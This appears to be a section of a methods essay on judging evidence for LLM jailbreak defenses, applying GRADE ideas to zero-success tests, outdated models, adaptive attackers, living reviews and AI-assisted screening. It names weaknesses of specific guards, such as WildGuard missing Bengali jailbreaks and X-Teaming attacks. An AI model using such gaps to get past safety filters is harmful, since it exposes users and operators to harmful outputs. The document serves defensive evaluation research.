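Developers sometimes report that no attack got past their defense. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

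$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Attempts, none successful | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 520 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

This is a one-sided limit. The usual two-sided interval puts the limit for 100 attempts at 3.6%.

An attacker with a 3% chance of success on each independent try has a 95% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. A test with no successes in 100 attempts can't rule out a rate this high, so it doesn't show that the defense would probably hold against the next 100.

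The limit is higher if the attempts resemble each other. Suppose the 100 attempts are ten wordings of each of ten requests, and results for the same request have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is then 3.7, so the test provides about as much information as 27 independent attempts, and the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

Small differences near zero are also weak evidence of which guard is better. Suppose guard A lets through none of 100 attempts and guard B lets through two. If the guards were equally good and two attempts got through in total, both would get past the same guard about half the time.

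Under GRADE, reviewers consider lowering the rating when the effect is very large and the study has few participants or events, even if the confidence interval lies entirely on the good side of the threshold. This rule guards only against chance, though. The 3% limit applies to attempts like those in the test, and an attacker can try other kinds.

### Evidence from older models

Many published defense results come from models such as Llama 2, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which newer systems have replaced. Recent comparisons haven't entirely solved this problem:

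| Source | Models tested with and without a guard | Other recent models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | None |
| Security Cube | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | Models from 2025, undefended |
| CASCADE | Vicuna-7B, GPT-3.5; combinations of defenses on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | None |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | None in the paid testing | Claude Sonnet 4.5, always guarded |
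| MLCommons | None | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, without an added guard |

Only CASCADE's follow-up appears to have tested guards on models from 2026, among these comparisons, and it tested the guards only in combination. A reviewer judging how well a single guard protects a leading 2026 model has to reason from older results.

Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, separate this situation from inconsistency. Reviewers who have results from both old and young patients can check whether the effect differs, but those who have results only from the young must rely on knowledge of how the treatment works, which is less secure.

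In medicine, Guyatt and colleagues say that differences between patients seldom justify a lower certainty rating, because relative effects are usually similar across populations. Jailbreak reviewers can't assume the same for every defense. SelfReminder worked far better on Llama-3-8B than on Mistral-7B, while Llama Guard's averages on the two models were much closer. When a defense has been tested only on old models, a reviewer could sensibly lower the rating by two levels for safety reminders and by one for guards.

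A guard's misses can still become more dangerous as the chatbot behind it improves. WildGuard missed most of a set of jailbreak prompts in Bengali. An attacker gains little from this if the chatbot answers badly in Bengali, but gains much more if the operator upgrades to a fluent model, even though WildGuard hasn't changed.

If a newer chatbot refuses more attacks by itself, a guard has fewer harmful answers to prevent. However, a harmful answer from a more capable model may do more damage, so the guard may still be important.

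#### When a virus changed faster than the trials

The COVID-19 pandemic provides a close medical parallel. In trials from 2020 and 2021, antibody drugs that bind to the virus's spike protein reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization recommended them. The spike then changed in the Omicron variant, and the antibodies neutralized that variant much less well in the laboratory. Although no trial had tested the drugs against Omicron, the guideline panel decided that the old trials now provided only very indirect evidence, and it made strong recommendations against the drugs.

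A reviewer of defenses can run a similar laboratory test in an afternoon by trying a guard on a current model with 100 requests. The result is more useful if the guard fails. Forty successful attacks would be reason enough not to rely on an older, better result. If none succeeded, the true success rate could still be 3%, and the reviewer would have learned little about attackers who adapt.

Reviewers must also decide whether to keep the old studies at all. Guyatt and colleagues describe the same problem with glucose monitors for diabetes, which have improved so quickly that guideline writers must choose between excluding studies of obsolete devices and including them at lower certainty. For jailbreak defenses, the choice could depend on what an operator can still install. A guard tested on Vicuna can protect a newer chatbot, so its results are worth keeping at a lower rating. A retrained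 version of Llama 2 is of little use to someone running a different model, although the training method may be worth testing again.

#### Comparators and outcomes

The baseline can also be a mismatch. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of 49 trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in which seven trials, all funded mainly by industry, began enrolling patients into a control treatment after another trial had shown it to be inferior. A paper that shows a new guard beating a perplexity filter has the same weakness for an operator who already runs WildGuard.

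Outcomes can be indirect too. Guyatt and colleagues would lower the rating by two levels if studies of kidney patients measured calcium and phosphate levels instead of fractures and heart attacks. They might lower it by only one level for bone density, which predicts fractures better. Attack success rate is also a stand-in, though it measures harmful compliance fairly directly if that is the review's stated outcome. A review that claims guards prevent crimes needs evidence that the blocked answers would have helped someone commit one, which few jailbreak studies try to provide.

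### Whether a review can keep up with attackers

Rating down for indirectness assumes that a true effect exists and that the studies missed it slightly. A critic of systematic reviews could reject that assumption for jailbreaks. A drug that dissolves blood clots works about as well today as it did when its trials ended, but a defense's effect decays because attackers learn. If a guard's relative reduction started at 90% and halved every year, it would be below 23% after two years, which is roughly how long a full Cochrane review takes. The published review would accurately report an effect that the guard had mostly lost.

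Doctors have had this problem with antibiotics for decades. They still use old trials because a drug's ability to cure infections with susceptible bacteria changes little over time. Hospitals separately track the share of infections that are still susceptible, which changes constantly, by regularly testing samples from patients.

A review of guards could make the same separation:

$$R(t) = [1 - s(t)]\,r_{\text{old}} + s(t)\,r_{\text{new}}$$

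Here R is the guard's overall relative reduction at time t, and s is the share of successful attacks on the unguarded system that use newer methods. The guard's reductions for older and newer attacks are r_old and r_new. WildGuard's reduction is about 95% for prompts collected from the web and zero for X-Teaming. With these values, the overall reduction falls from about 86% to 38% when X-Teaming's share of successful attacks rises from 10% to 60%, even though the guard performs the same against each type of attack.

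Jailbreak defenses differ from antibiotics in a few ways. Companies could estimate s from their chat logs, but they have no public equivalent of a hospital's resistance figures. Resistance sometimes declines when doctors use a drug less, while a published jailbreak stays public. An attacker can also invent a method for one particular guard, so r_new may be a number no study has measured. Defenders also have an advantage, because a developer can retrain a guard much faster than a drug company can develop a new antibiotic.

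Reviewers could report effects by date, threat model and attacker effort instead of giving one average. This works well for attackers who copy old prompts, because a fixed guard should give similar results on the same prompts regardless of the test date. It works less well for attackers who adapt. Three periods, three threat models and three levels of effort make 27 combinations, so even 60 studies would provide only about two for each, and few teams have tested the same guard at different times.

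Even a well-filled table only describes past tests. A guard that resisted experts for 1,000 hours in June may fail in July because somebody published a new technique, so a single pooled percentage is a poor forecast of how it will perform against adaptive attackers. Dated results are still useful, especially the failures, because a guard that failed against a low-effort attack last year will probably fail against it again unless someone has fixed it. For successes, reviewers should report when the test took place, how long it lasted, and how skilled the testers were.

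### Living reviews

A review that reports dated results has to keep adding new ones. A *living* systematic review does this continuously. *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI* (Song, Lian and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's basis to work in 2014 and says that COVID-19 gave researchers more reason to use it. Reviewers repeat four phases for each update: searching and selecting studies, extracting data and assessing bias, analyzing the results, and publishing.

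Song and colleagues' review is a living review. They set up monthly updates from five databases for a year, and planned to consider ending the updates if the evidence became conclusive, the topic stopped mattering for decisions, no new eligible studies appeared in 12 months, or the money ran out. For a review of jailbreak defenses, the first three seem unlikely to happen soon. Such a review would probably end for lack of money, so its team should say in advance how readers will know that the updates have stopped.

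The team also needs rules for individual results, which can expire while the review continues. The guard-classifier protocol could include these:

| Event | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes an adaptive test of an included guard | Adds the result and rates the certainty again within a month |
| Someone publishes a working attack on an included guard | Adds a warning immediately, then checks the attack |
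| A developer releases a new version of a guard | Keeps the old result under the old version's name |
| A developer withdraws a tested model | Moves the result out of the main table unless the guard is still in use |
| Nobody has re-tested a guard for a year | Considers lowering the rating for indirectness |

One year is an arbitrary limit, but the team should choose some limit before seeing the results. Otherwise it could retire old failures and keep old successes. It should also archive retired results, because reviewers need them to learn how quickly defenses lose their effect.

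Frequent updating raises the risk of false positives. If a team tests a useless guard for significance at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data, it has about a 19% chance of finding a "significant" benefit at least once. A stricter threshold at each update can correct for this.

### Using language models to do the reviewing

Monthly updates are a lot of work for a small team, and language models could take over some of it. Song and colleagues found 24 studies that used or developed automated tools for living reviews. Nine of them reported recall, the share of relevant items that the tool found, and the average was 96%. Precision ranged from 0.2% to 100% in eight studies. At 0.2%, a person has to check 500 items to find one relevant item. Only three studies showed that the tools improved efficiency.

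#### Screening abstracts

Reviewers can check one model's screening decisions against those of models from other companies. Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, accepted a decision only if three models agreed, and left the remaining abstracts to people. In one of their own datasets, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet agreed on 402 of 471 abstracts, with 98% recall and 92% precision on those 402. A majority vote on all 471 had 92% recall and 78% precision.

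This comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because abstracts on which three models agree are probably easier to classify. Across the six datasets, the models agreed on 57% to 85% of abstracts, and recall on those ranged from 85% to 100%. At 85% recall, the models would unanimously reject about one in seven of the relevant papers in that group, and no person would look at them again. A person screening abstracts alone also wrongly excludes 13% of relevant studies, according to an estimate cited by Cochrane and three other review organizations.

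#### Grading risk of bias

Models have done worse at grading risk of bias. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, gave four models 200 trials that human reviewers had already graded. For the 100 trials graded with RoB 2, Cohen's kappa between a model and the human reviewers was 0.06 to 0.13. Human reviewers typically reach only 0.15 to 0.20 with each other, so RoB 2 itself may be part of the problem. Agreement between two runs of the same model was also limited, with a kappa of 0.34 to 0.52. Most of the models rated far too many trials as having at least some concerns.

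Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, got results that look much better. They turned RoB 2's decision rules into a detailed prompt for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and ran it twice on 29 trials. The model matched Cochrane's reviewers on 73% of domain judgments in the first run and 76% in the second. However, the reviewers had rated 114 of the 145 domains "low risk", so a rater who always chose "low risk" would have matched them on 79%. The model did detect some of the problems that such a rater would miss, with an average sensitivity of 61% in the first run and 53% in the second.

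Lai and colleagues also sorted the model's 74 disagreements with Cochrane by cause. In 55 cases, the model had extracted the same facts as the reviewers but judged them differently, and in the other 19 it had extracted different information. This suggests that in reviews of defenses, a model could record how many attempts each attacker had and who ran the test, and people could decide how much bias those conditions caused.

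Newer models have since replaced all the ones named in these studies, so the evidence about AI reviewers is indirect, like much of the evidence about defenses. Jailbreak papers may also cause trouble that medical papers don't, because they quote attack prompts that could make a model follow the wrong instructions or refuse to read on. A team probably shouldn't use a company's model to grade that company's guard.

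#### Cochrane's position

Cochrane and three other organizations allow review authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigor (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025, *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*). Authors remain responsible for the result, people must oversee the tools, and the review must disclose any use of AI that makes or suggests judgments.

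The accompanying guidance is stricter for some tasks. Flemyng and Lenkewitz explain in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* that a person can check an AI draft of a question or some text, but for screening, data extraction and quality assessment, reviewers have to test the tool within their own review. A team reviewing defenses could have people screen a few hundred abstracts first, then compare the model's decisions with theirs.

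There is no agreed standard for how accurate a tool must be. Cochrane has set limits for its own trial of AI tools on roughly 15 review updates. Flemyng reports in *Right tool, right job* that the trial will drop a screening tool if its measured sensitivity is below 80%, or if even the upper end of the confidence interval is below 95%. For data extraction, the corresponding limits are 92% and 97%. Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions and aimed to have results in late 2026. The trial protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026), also covers risk-of-bias assessment, where better evidence is most needed.

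### Acting while certainty is low

An operator has to decide whether to install a guard even if the best available rating is "low". GRADE separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of a recommendation. In *Core GRADE 7*, Guyatt (2025) says guideline writers should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. When certainty is low, their recommendations should be conditional except in special circumstances. The usual example is a life-threatening illness for which a treatment may help and there is little else to try.

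Requiring strong evidence before installing a defense can leave users unprotected for a long time. A good adaptive test needs skilled attackers and a comparison with the undefended model, and may take months to organize. By the time it is finished, the operator may have moved to a new model, which makes the evidence indirect again, so an operator who insists on high certainty for the current model might never install a defense.

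Medicine also has examples of the opposite mistake. Guyatt and colleagues mention the "misguided enthusiasm" for hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which rested on indirect evidence. Guards also wrongly block some requests, add delay and cost money.

Sometimes a rough calculation is enough to make a decision even when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose a chatbot gets a million ordinary requests and 1,000 jailbreak attempts a month, and 80 of the attempts succeed. A guard would wrongly block one in 1,000 ordinary requests and could reduce successful attacks by anywhere from 10% to 90%. Each month it would wrongly refuse 1,000 requests and prevent between 8 and 72 harmful answers, which is between 14 and 125 wrong refusals for each harmful answer prevented. If the operator would accept 125, the guard is worth installing, and better evidence wouldn't change that.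 If the operator would accept only 50, the decision depends on the true reduction, and a better test is worth paying for.

Installing a guard is easy to reverse, unlike many medical treatments. The operator can first run it without letting it block anything, count how many ordinary requests it flags, and try known attacks on the actual chatbot. After turning on blocking, the operator can set a date to review the decision.

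Deciding whether to release a dangerous capability *because* a guard is in place is harder. If a company's model could help someone make a weapon, low-certainty evidence is enough to justify adding a guard, but it is a poor reason to believe that the guard makes release safe. Requiring strong evidence before release doesn't delay protection, since the company can keep the capability locked while it runs the tests.
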